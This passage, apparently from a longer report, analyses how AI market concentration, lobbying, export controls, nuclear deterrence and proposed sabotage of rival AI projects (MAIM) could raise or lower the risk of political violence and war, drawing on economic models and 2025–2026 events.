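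Similar acts over AI would be a clear warning, such as a governor using armed officers against federal agents or a president sending troops to protect construction that a court had stopped. Threats against local officials and sabotage of power lines would matter too, but a few violent individuals are much less dangerous to a federation than two governments with armed forces.

An earlier sign would be a state or federal government openly refusing to obey a final court ruling about AI revenue or regulation. Even if the refusal were peaceful, the other side would have to give in, offer a new deal or use force.

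## Market competition as a check on political power

Companies can check a government if they have money and organization that it does not control. Competition among companies could limit conflict by eroding the rents that people might otherwise fight over. It also spreads wealth among many people, so opponents of the government can raise money and hire lawyers without its permission. And it lets ambitious people get rich by starting a business, which gives them less reason to seek control of the state. But in much of the world, the rents that a few powerful groups share may stop those groups from fighting.

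### Open and limited access orders

In *Limited Access Orders in the Developing World*, North, Wallis and colleagues (2007) divide modern societies into two types. In an open access order, any citizen can start a company, a party or a church, and the courts enforce everyone's contracts. In a limited access order, the state reserves these rights for powerful groups, which earn rents because nobody else may compete with them. Only about two dozen rich countries have open access orders.

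Economic and political competition protect each other in an open order. New companies keep eroding the rents of old ones. If the government grants one company a privilege, the companies harmed by that privilege can organize against it. A governing party also cannot ruin its opponents by cutting off their income, so losing an election is less disastrous. The government controls the army and police and follows constitutional rules about using them.

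In a limited order, several groups can call on armed men. Their leaders divide up the economy, perhaps with one faction running the ports and another the cement trade. Fighting would destroy much of the income from these businesses, so every faction has a reason to keep the peace. This lasts until a shock, such as a new technology, changes how much force each faction can use. The factions then have to renegotiate who gets what, and they may not reach an agreement.

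Suppose two factions evenly split 60 a year in taxes and 100 a year in rents from protected businesses, so each gets 80. A long war would destroy the rents but not the taxes. The table shows what a faction could expect from fighting, excluding the costs of the war.

| Rents | Type of fight | Each faction's share in peace | Expected from fighting with a 50% chance | Expected with a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
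| 100 | Long war that destroys the rents | 80 | 30 | 54 |
| 20 | Long war that destroys the rents | 40 | 30 | 54 |
| 100 | Quick coup that preserves the rents | 80 | 80 | 144 |

In the first row, even a faction that is almost sure to win does better by keeping the peace. In the second, a reform has opened the protected businesses to competition and cut the rents to 20. A faction that becomes much stronger would now rather fight than keep its present share. The factions could still agree on a new split, but the weaker one might fear further demands, as Finland did in 1939.

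Opening a country's markets to bring peace can backfire in a limited order, because competition can destroy the reason for keeping the peace. According to a summary by GSDRC, a research service for aid agencies, the paper concludes that ending violence in such places means building a basic limited order first, with an open one as a long-term goal.

Concentrated AI rents could also discourage conflict, since a long war would destroy much of them. The last row of the table shows when a quick coup becomes attractive. At even odds, a coup offers each faction only what it already has, so any losses from fighting make peace the better choice. If automated weapons raised one faction's chance of winning to 90%, a coup would be worth 144 to it. Shared AI rents may therefore keep the peace only while no faction is confident of winning quickly.

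North and colleagues interpret history but do not test their interpretation statistically. Nearly all open orders are rich, so it is hard to tell whether open access or wealth keeps them peaceful. Countries can also move back toward limited access. In this account, Germany was close to becoming an open order in 1913, but under the Nazis it became more like a basic limited order, in which nearly every organization depends on the state.

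### How market power can buy political power

Companies want to protect their rents from competitors, and political power can help them do it. Zingales (2017), in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, describes a "Medici vicious circle," named after the banking family that came to rule Florence, in which a company uses money to gain political power, then uses that power to make more money. Market power strengthens this cycle because a dominant company has more to offer politicians, including jobs after they leave office. It also has more to lose if a government takes its rents.

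His most extreme example is the English East India Company. It received a 15-year monopoly in 1600 and kept at least part of it for 233 years by lobbying, paying bribes and lending money to the government. By 1764 it was the real ruler of Bengal. More than 10 million Bengalis starved after a drought during which the company raised its land tax.

Modern companies seldom need to spend much on politics. Google spent $16 million on lobbying in 2014, or 0.02% of its revenue. Zingales suggests that companies often win cheaply because the public is too disorganized to oppose them, so he recommends looking at what they get instead of what they spend. One study he cites found that regulators were 44.7% less likely to take action against banks that lobbied. That may exaggerate the effect, because banks that lobby probably differ in other ways.

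Changing the formal rules may not stop an elite from using its wealth to keep political power. In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008), Acemoglu and Robinson distinguish the power that laws give people, such as the vote, from the power that comes from money, weapons or organization. When a reform gives citizens more legal power, an elite can respond by spending more on bribes, political parties or paramilitaries.

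A simple version of their model has 10 landowners employing 1,000 workers, who each produce 1. If the landowners have to compete for workers, the workers earn the full 1,000. If the landowners can hold wages down, a tenth of the output is wasted and they take 40% of the remaining 900, or 36 each, while each worker loses 0.46. Each landowner therefore has about 78 times as much at stake as a worker, and the landowners can organize more easily because there are only 10 of them. If the workers then gain the right to vote, and this adds as much to their political strength as the landowners can buy for 5, the landowners may spend 5 more and win as often as before.

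Something like this happened in the American South after the Civil War. Former slaves gained the vote, but planters kept a system of low-wage plantation labor for decades. The planters and their allies made it hard for workers to move, took away their votes and terrorized them with lynchings.

Competition weakens an elite's response because the elite has less to gain from political power. If the landowners could take only 5% of the 900, each would gain 4.5 instead of 36 and have less reason to spend money on politics. In the model, however, making democracy somewhat stronger can lead the elite to spend more on controlling it, because they fear what future governments will do. Democracy may become permanent only if its institutions are strong enough.

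Stakes in the AI industry could be just as lopsided. A rule that moves $10 billion a year from 100 million users to one company costs each user $100 a year, which is too little for most of them to lobby against it.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

Much of the AI industry's election money goes through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, gets much of its funding from people connected to OpenAI. Anthropic has given $20 million to a group in a rival network, Public First, which favors more regulation.

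The two networks together spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, according to an Intercept analysis summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in the New York legislature. He lost his primary for Congress in June, but it is unclear whether he would have won without the spending. Leading the Future also moved more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says breaks disclosure rules.

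Most Republicans whom AI super PACs supported in the general election lost, including their biggest bet, a candidate in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). By late October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general election races and held $34 million in cash.

*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analyzed more than 300 online ad campaigns. One ad praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA," while another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior." These ads fit Zingales's observation that companies want friends in both parties and care little about which one wins.

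These sums are tiny for the industry. Nvidia earns $50.7 million in operating income in less than an hour and a half. If Zingales is right, low spending is weak evidence about influence, and what the industry has obtained from government is a better guide. That record is mixed. Nvidia won permission to sell powerful chips to China, but had to hand over a quarter of the revenue. President Trump's order against state AI laws gave many companies what they wanted, but legislators in both parties kept writing them.

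The split between the two networks is also evidence against the loop, because a single dominant AI company would have had no industry rival to fund the other side's advertisements. But competition between donors does not give ordinary voters more influence, and candidates may still worry more about offending either network than about what their constituents want.

### Shared owners and antitrust cases

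The leading AI companies compete, but investments and supply deals make them less independent of one another. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025. Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic, rent computers to it and compete with it. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, which both use its chips. In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission warned that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could make it costly for developers to switch providers.

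An AI developer might hesitate to oppose a company that owns part of it and supplies its computing power. Anthropic and OpenAI reduce this risk by using several cloud providers. Still, counting each developer as a separate center of power overstates how widely the industry's power is spread.

Antitrust law is the usual way to break up such power, and Google's history shows that it can work, though slowly. During the Obama administration, FTC staff concluded that Google was unlawfully protecting its search monopoly, but the commissioners dropped the case. Zingales wonders whether that decision was related to the 427 visits that people from Google and associated organizations made to the White House between 2009 and 2015. The Justice Department sued Google in 2020 and won in 2024.

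In September 2025 the judge in that case barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its AI app, Gemini. He refused to make it sell its browser, Chrome, partly because AI companies had become serious competitors in search. Both sides appealed. In November 2025 another judge rejected the FTC's attempt to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp, finding that Meta no longer had a monopoly because it faced competitors such as TikTok. The European Commission opened a case in December 2025 over Meta's rules keeping rival AI assistants off WhatsApp.

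These cases are about how products reach users, and none would change who makes advanced chips. Governments can also use antitrust law for their own ends. In September 2025, while Chinese and American officials were holding trade talks, China's regulator announced that Nvidia had violated the country's antimonopoly law.

### Rivalry among models

Competition among AI models is intense. In October 2026, four companies had models within five points of each other on one widely used index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with a score of 58. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 55, and the next models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all scored 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). By December 3, a newer Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, led a related index, so a new leading model does not always mean a new leading company.

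Open-weight models further limit rents because users do not have to pay the developer. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched the best open one. On December 3, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

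Suppose a new model earns its developer an extra $1 billion a month until a free model catches up. A three-month lead is then worth $3 billion, and a one-year lead is worth $12 billion.

The size of the gap depends on the test. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for questions they have seen. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. A company that wanted to use AI for political advantage could keep its best model to itself, so its real lead might be longer than public tests show.

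Prices have fallen sharply as well. According to Stanford HAI, the price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (pieces of text) between November 2022 and October 2024. At its release, Kimi K3.1 Pro cost half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. Lower prices benefit users and leave less rent from selling models for anyone to capture.

### Monopolies beneath the models

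Cheaper models do not necessarily reduce rent across the industry. Suppose customers pay $1,000 to use a model, with $600 covering computing and $400 going to the developer as profit. If competition from an equally good open model eliminates that profit, customers pay 40% less for the same service. If they then use twice as much, spending on computing rises from $600 to $1,200. Much of that money goes to Nvidia and the cloud companies. Amazon rents out computers, so it has a commercial reason to give Ergo away.

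Competition among AI models does little to reduce the incentive for a coup, because the profits move to less competitive stages of production, where a government can still tax them.

Competition among AI developers helps prevent one company from controlling what AI will do for people. If a developer made its model favor one party, users could switch to another developer's model. A government that wanted every AI system to refuse to criticize it would have to pressure many developers, and it could not recall weights that people had already downloaded. But downloaded models still need chips to run, and new ones need many more chips to train. Competition among developers does little to limit the power of a government that can cut off chips or order cloud companies to drop a customer.

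Even companies with strong monopolies depend on other companies. ASML, TSMC and Nvidia can each stop the others from making advanced chips, but none can produce them alone. This dependence gives them a reason to bargain with each other, though it does not protect customers who need all three.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

A company can also lose a dispute with the government. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract prohibited using Anthropic's model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts.

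Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, drawing on a court opinion. On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept the new terms, and it refused on February 26. On March 3, he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and on March 6 his department ordered it removed within 180 days. Hegseth also told military contractors not to do business with Anthropic, and Trump banned its products across the government. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

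Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). She also blocked Trump's ban and the order to contractors. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation.

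On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. In three major cases since 2018, the full court had reversed rulings that sided with the executive branch.

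Competition made it easier for both Anthropic and the Defense Department to walk away. The department could turn to other suppliers, and OpenAI announced an agreement with it within days of Anthropic's refusal. Anthropic could afford to refuse because it had many other customers. If Anthropic had been the only supplier of advanced AI, its refusal might have kept the military from using AI in ways the company opposed, but an unelected company would have had a veto over national defense. Competition removes that veto, but it also means that one company's refusal cannot restrain a government that finds a more willing supplier.

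The case lends some support to an objection from AIER, a free-market research institute, that Zingales overlooks how governments can take practical control of companies without owning them. He does warn that a state that is too strong will be tempted to expropriate companies, and he favors a balance in which neither side dominates. But in his loop, companies capture the government. When a company depends on export licenses and federal contracts, the government may be the one applying pressure.

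### Harm to democracy and the risk of violence

Anthropic's disagreement with the government is a dispute rather than a conflict, because nobody used force and the two sides are still arguing in court. This is true even if the government's actions were as harmful as Anthropic says.

Zingales gives good reasons to think that powerful companies in concentrated markets can shape laws and regulation in their favor, which harms democracy without any violence. On the evidence so far, AI companies have tried hard to influence politics and have often failed.

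The evidence that concentration causes violence is much weaker. The East India Company had its own army, and authorities in the American South often failed to protect Black citizens or took part in the violence themselves. Zingales expects companies to use private violence when a state is too weak to enforce property rights. Where the state firmly controls the use of force, lobbying is cheaper and safer than violence. Neither he nor Acemoglu and Robinson test whether more concentrated markets lead to more violence in countries where the state has that control.

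Competition can also be violent if no law restrains it. In Mexico, killings increased after 2006 as the government's campaign against large drug cartels helped split them into smaller rival groups.

Concentration might still lead to violence indirectly, by closing off peaceful ways to compete. In 1477 the Medici's allies in Florence changed the inheritance law, which cost the Pazzi, a rival banking family, a fortune. The next year the Pazzi and their allies, who had other grievances and some support from the pope, killed Giuliano de' Medici and wounded his brother Lorenzo in the cathedral. The Medici dominated the courts and councils, so the Pazzi could not expect a fair hearing there. Anthropic, by contrast, could sue the government and has won in one of the two courts.

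## Deterrence and trade dependence between states

Anthropic could take its dispute with the Defense Department to court, but no court can force one powerful government to obey another. Governments therefore rely more on making war too damaging to be worth starting. Deterrence does this through threats, and trade does it by giving each side something to lose. Rapid progress in AI could weaken both.

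Nuclear deterrence works mostly through fear of retaliation. It depends on second-strike capability, a country's ability to survive a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker's cities. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, call this capability central to why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the work people do.

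### How a fast shift in power can start a war

Deterrence can fail if a state expects to be much weaker soon. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100 a year for ten years, and a war would cost each of them 150. The declining state has a 0.5 chance of winning a war now, but only a 0.1 chance a year from now. For that state, fighting now is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 150 = 350. If it waits, it can get at most 100 this year. After that, fighting for the remaining 900 would be worth 0.1 × 900 − 150 = −60, so it could no longer threaten war and could demand nothing. It will attack unless somebody can guarantee it about 350.

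The rising state would pay 350 for peace, because it would keep 650 and could expect only 350 from a war. But at least 250 of the payment would have to come in later years, when the rising state would have little reason to pay. This is Powell's commitment problem again. The table shows how the declining state's choice depends on how much strength it loses in the first year.

| Chance of winning a year from now | Value of fighting then | Most it can count on if it waits | Better choice now |
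|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 255 | 355 | Wait |
| 0.40 | 210 | 310 | Attack |
| 0.10 | Below 0 | 100 | Attack |

If the declining state's chance of winning fell by 0.05 every year, that chance would reach 0.1 after eight years without the state ever having a good reason to attack. The rising state would end up just as dominant, but the two sides could adjust the division a little each year.

The theory doesn't explain every war. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that Germany and Japan were weak but rising when they entered the Second World War, while models like Powell's predict that a rising state will wait. A fast shift in power doesn't always cause a war either. The United States had the world's only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and knew that the Soviet Union wanted its own, but did not attack.

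Powell adds that peace can fail because it is expensive to maintain. If keeping up with a rival's weapons costs 50 a year for ten years, a war that costs 300 and ends the threat may look cheaper. An AI arms race could create this incentive for war even if neither side expected to fall behind.

### Economic growth and the balance of power

AI could shift power by making one country's economy grow much faster than another's. Suppose two rivals start with equal economies, and each one's chance of winning a war equals its share of their combined output. If one grows by 20% a year and the other by 3%, the slower state's chance falls from 0.5 to about 0.46 in the first year. In the earlier example, the slower state would still do better to wait, and would attack only if its rival grew by more than about 29% a year. No large economy has come close to sustaining that rate. Growth alone is therefore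 dangerous only if AI brings something like the industrial explosion that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe.

Even then, a bigger economy might not be much use against a nuclear power. Fearon, whose work on bargaining underlies much of this argument, makes this point in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and American superiority has not persuaded it to stop developing them.

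Fearon compares wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches because the stronger side usually won. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A much richer state can lose if it cares less about what is at stake.

States without nuclear weapons have more to fear. Fearon accepts that AI could help an early user seize their territory, as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh. But he guesses that AI would usually help defenders more, because attackers are exposed when they cross open ground. An army also needs time to build new weapons and learn to use them, which would slow the shift in power.

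### AI and nuclear retaliation

A far more dangerous shift would occur if AI let one state disarm a nuclear rival. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman examine the claim that the United States must be first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all thinking. People who favor the race often assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman reply that, if so, a rival has good reason to attack American data centers and chip factories before the project succeeds. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope to keep the war limited.

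They are testing the logic of the race and do not argue that superintelligence would have this effect. They also think a decisive advantage would require a sudden leap in military power, because other states could keep up with gradual progress.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that even without superintelligence, AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture by the mid-2030s. A country with a lead in AI could then build enough of it to make a disarming strike realistic, while a country with weaker AI would struggle to respond in time.

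This argument holds only if the gap in AI capability lasts long enough for the leading state to build weapons. On public tests, the best Chinese models are only a few months behind. But China has far less compute, and governments may have stronger models than the public does, so the military gap could be larger.

Disarming a nuclear power is also very hard. Suppose a state keeps 200 nuclear weapons in separate places, and an attack has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance that at least one survives is about 87%. If the attack has a 99.9% chance of destroying each weapon, the chance that at least one survives is still about 18%.

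Fearon emphasizes that nobody could test such an attack beforehand, so a leader would not know which of these figures was right. The other side could also make the attack harder by adding decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, or moving missile submarines into lakes such as Baikal. If AI made missile defenses nearly perfect, a state could instead smuggle small nuclear weapons into its rival's territory.

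This is a strong case that AI is unlikely to end nuclear deterrence, but some of the remedies are frightening. A bomb hidden in a foreign city could go off by accident, and a missile that accepts no messages after launch cannot be called back. Fearon acknowledges that trying to restore deterrence could bring new dangers. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, who specialize in technology and national security, also expect deterrence to survive. They said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI could still lead to arms races, riskier nuclear postures and dangerously short response times.

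A state might also attack because it wrongly believes that its deterrent is about to fail. In another chapter of the same collection, Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they expect AI to do. Sarah Kreps, also in that collection, argues that a long period of uncertainty before AGI would be the main danger, and that a faster and more open race might be safer.

Fearon's analysis suggests that openness would help if leaders' fears were exaggerated. But if a rival really were about to gain a decisive advantage, better information would make an attack more likely. Powell notes that Britain went to war in 1939 because, as it became more certain about Hitler's aims, it concluded that it could not satisfy him.

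Speed also leaves leaders less time to correct mistakes. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours if events had moved ten times faster. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought a 24-hour deadline would have led the American side to choose a much riskier course.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang propose that states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival bidding for dominance could secretly disrupt the rival's AI training. If that failed, it could escalate to open cyberattacks and then to bombing data centers. Each government would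 expect its rivals to stop its own project in the same way, so none would make the attempt.

Hendrycks and his coauthors want governments to announce these steps in advance, build data centers far from cities and let rivals inspect them. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which depends mainly on the threat of retaliation, MAIM depends mainly on the threat to make the project itself fail, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* explains.

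The proposal has some logic. If the declining state in the earlier example could keep its chance of winning at 0.5 with a cheap cyberattack, it would not need to start a war that costs it 150. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja defend the plan against its critics by arguing that a superpower would not stay passive while a rival gained an insurmountable lead in AI. If they are right, superpowers will threaten sabotage anyway, and agreed rules might make those threats less dangerous.

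Critics doubt that governments could agree on what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks has suggested a red line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research without people. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute focused on the dangers of advanced AI, objects that companies will approach this point gradually, and each step might look too small to justify an attack. The same systems can do ordinary programming, and developers can make a model more capable after training it.

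Detection is just as difficult. MIRI points out that the plan is circular, because a state is supposed to win inspections by threatening an attack but may need inspections to know when the threat applies. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford adds that it can be hard to tell who carried out sabotage. A false alarm could be disastrous. If two governments each had a 3% chance per year of mistaking an ordinary project for a bid for dominance, the chance of at least one mistake in ten years would be 46%.

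Sabotage may also only delay a project. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian equipment for enriching uranium, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If an AI training run goes wrong, the developer can return to an earlier saved copy. In the simulation exercises MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept making progress. Bombing would have to be extensive because most AI compute is outside the largest data centers, although a single project might depend on just a few sites.

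If delay is not enough to deter a rival, a government may threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI, which raises the risk of a wider war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly warns that if companies learn to protect their projects from hackers and other saboteurs, missile strikes would be the only threat left and deterrence would become dangerously unstable.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls the destruction of data centers a dramatic escalation from current relations between the United States and China, and notes that past sabotage typically happened in wartime. Exceptions include Israel's destruction of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and the Israeli and American bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Because neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, those attacks were much less risky than bombing data centers in the United States or China would be.

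The proposal is therefore more convincing as a warning about what frightened governments might do than as a stable way to keep peace. Two alternatives from RAND rely less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and greater resilience. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes making the AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing defenses against an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons. A state that expected to survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to attack first.

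### Iran's strikes on data centers in the Gulf

On March 1, 2026, during a war already under way, Iran targeted two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain. Clancy and Naugle report that the damage caused regional outages. A month later, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia among the American companies it considered military targets in the Gulf. It then threatened to destroy Stargate, a $30 billion data center project in the Emirates, but it did not carry out these later threats.

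The strikes show that data centers are vulnerable even when a company has several in the same region. An attacker knows where the buildings are and can keep trying. If defenders shoot down 90% of incoming drones, an attacker who sends 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one through. If each drone costs $50,000, that attack costs $1 million. One drone would probably not destroy a large data center, but it might damage the power supply or cooling and put much of the site out of action.

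The strikes are weaker evidence about preventive war. Iran was already fighting, and the attacks do not seem to have been meant to stop a rival from building more advanced AI. The United States also kept most of its ability to develop AI despite the regional outages, since most American compute is on its own soil. An attack on that compute would risk a war with a nuclear power.

American military strength did not protect the Gulf sites. A country that hosts foreign data centers may gain income and closer ties with the United States, but it also gives enemies of the United States a target. Defending the sites also costs money, and companies may prefer to spread their work among smaller data centers in different places.

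### Unequal dependence and chokepoints

Trade can discourage war because fighting would interrupt it. But trade can also give one state power over another. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that this power comes from the ability to stop trading, and belongs to whichever side could more easily do without the trade. In 1938, Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's. Germany could threaten to stop buying Bulgarian goods because it would have lost little by doing so.

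Suppose a break in trade would cost one state 5 a year and the other 50. The first state can credibly threaten a break to demand a concession worth up to 50. This advantage shrinks if the second state finds other suppliers. If its losses fall from 50 in the first year to 30 in the second and 10 in the third, it may endure the break.

Hirschman mainly studied pairs of trading countries. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman showed in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that a state can also gain power over countries with which it trades very little, if their business passes through a hub it controls. SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments, is one such hub. A state can watch what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut a rival out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Ereli (2026) applies both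 mechanisms to AI in *The Compute Hierarchy*.

A government with power over a cloud company may be able to learn who is training large models and order the company to drop a customer. It has less control over chips it has already let companies export. The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* points out that nobody can recall those chips, while a company can end access to a model it hosts at any time.

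As the political scientist Dale Copeland has argued, whether trade dependence discourages war depends on what leaders expect to happen to the trade. Suppose a state earns 50 a year from trade with a rival and expects to do so for ten years. It could seize territory worth 200 in a war that would cost 150, but the war would also end the trade, losing it 500 and leaving it 450 worse off overall. If it expects the rival to stop trading anyway, it has no trade to lose and would gain 50 by fighting.

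Japan got most of its oil from the United States, which froze Japanese assets in July 1941 and cut off the oil. Japan's leaders wanted to seize oil fields in Southeast Asia before Japan's reserves ran out, and they attacked Pearl Harbor that December partly to keep the American fleet from interfering. The United States had hoped that economic pressure would restrain Japan, but the embargo gave Japan's leaders a reason to fight soon.

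### Controls on chips and minerals

American export controls on computer technology are older than today's AI industry. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration argued for years about whether India could buy an American supercomputer, and eventually approved a less powerful model. The controls on AI chips began in October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024.

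In January 2025, the Biden administration extended the approach to most of the world. Its AI Diffusion Rule gave close allies nearly unrestricted access to American chips, denied access to adversaries and set limits for many countries in between. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May and began negotiating with countries one at a time. Ereli notes that both administrations treated access to chips as something the US government could grant or refuse. In the Gulf, access became part of wider deals about investment and security.

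The controls fit Farrell and Newman's theory, because the United States can restrict chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines. But this power has limits. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the rules, and The Cairo Review argues that restrictions encourage China to develop its own technology. The United States has since allowed China to buy the more powerful H200 in return for a share of the revenue.

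The export controls could lower the risk of war if they slow a Chinese project that Washington fears, because American leaders would have less reason to consider a preventive attack. But they could also raise the risk by making Chinese leaders think that their country is falling behind for good. A permanent ban would give China less to lose by fighting, while sales that Washington could stop later would give it some reason for restraint.

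China has used its own chokepoints in response. In December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers. In October 2025, it announced broad new controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff, but within three weeks the two governments agreed to suspend many of their latest measures for a year.

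Hirschman's theory explains why the mineral threat was so strong. China earns so little from gallium that it gives up almost nothing by withholding it. The United States gives up much more when it blocks chips. The H200s that officials have approved for China would be worth about $14.5 billion at an assumed $25,000 each.

The truce resembled deterrence, since each side could badly hurt the other and both stepped back. But fear of retaliation had not stopped either side from imposing controls. Each side's leverage may also fade. Japan bought about 90% of its rare earths from China before a dispute between the two countries in 2010, but had cut that share to about 60% a decade later. The chip and mineral controls are not conflict in the sense used here, though they could make a later conflict more or less attractive.

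### Taiwan

Taiwan's situation involves both trade dependence and military deterrence. China claims the island, and the United States does not say clearly whether it would defend Taiwan. MIRI uses this as an example of deterrence in which the red line is a large-scale attack. The threatened response includes possible American military intervention and severe economic penalties.

Many Taiwanese hope that the island's chip industry, which they call a "silicon shield," adds to this protection. The United States has more reason to defend a place that makes nearly all advanced AI chips, and China would suffer too if a war stopped Taiwan's exports. But the chip industry cannot be the main reason for peace. When TSMC opened in 1987, China had already gone almost four decades without invading Taiwan, although it had shelled islands that Taiwan held.

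The shield is also weaker against a government that can't buy the best chips. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States adds 100 units of compute a year, 95 of them from Taiwan, while China adds 15, 10 of them from its own factories. If a war destroyed Taiwan's chip industry, the United States would add only 5 units a year and China would add 10. A Chinese government that feared a decisive American lead might attack even if it expected the war to destroy Taiwan's factories, because it can't buy their best chips and the United States would lose more.

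The enormous risks of an invasion weigh against this motive. China could lose many ships and soldiers, much of its foreign trade and perhaps the war itself. Destroying the factories would not remove the compute the United States already has, and American companies would try to build new factories elsewhere. To invade for this reason, a Chinese leader would have to believe both that AI was about to transform the military balance and that a few years' delay would be enough to prevent it.

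AI could also make an invasion of Taiwan easier. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces in the Western Pacific early in a war, although those forces are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles. He suggests making the forces harder to find and destroy. Doing so would probably deter an attack more than Taiwan's importance as a chipmaker does, because it would lower China's chance of winning.

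If some chip production moved out of Taiwan, the United States would lose less from a Chinese attack, so China would have less reason to attack for the sake of AI. But the United States might also have less reason to defend the island. The move would be safest if Washington first convinced Beijing that its commitment to Taiwan's defense did not depend on chips.

### Concentration and the speed of change

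The argument about war between major powers depends more on speed than on concentration. Most of the world's AI compute is already in one country, and no major power has attacked it. In the ten-year example, the declining state ends up equally weak in the fast and slow cases, but it has a reason to attack only in the fast one. Katzke and Futerman's argument also depends on a sudden leap.

A fast rise in wealth matters here only if it also changes military power fast. Nvidia's profits doubled in about a year without making the United States any better at destroying Chinese submarines. If Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, even a very fast rise in AI wealth would do little to change the balance between nuclear powers.

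Concentration can still make shifts in power more sudden. Powell discusses Fearon's model of two states bargaining over land that also gives them military strength. If each small piece of land changes the balance only slightly, the weaker state gives up one piece after another and the two never fight. But if one piece is a mountain pass that gives its owner a large advantage, the weaker state may fight to keep it. A chip factory that nobody can replace could have the same effect as the pass.

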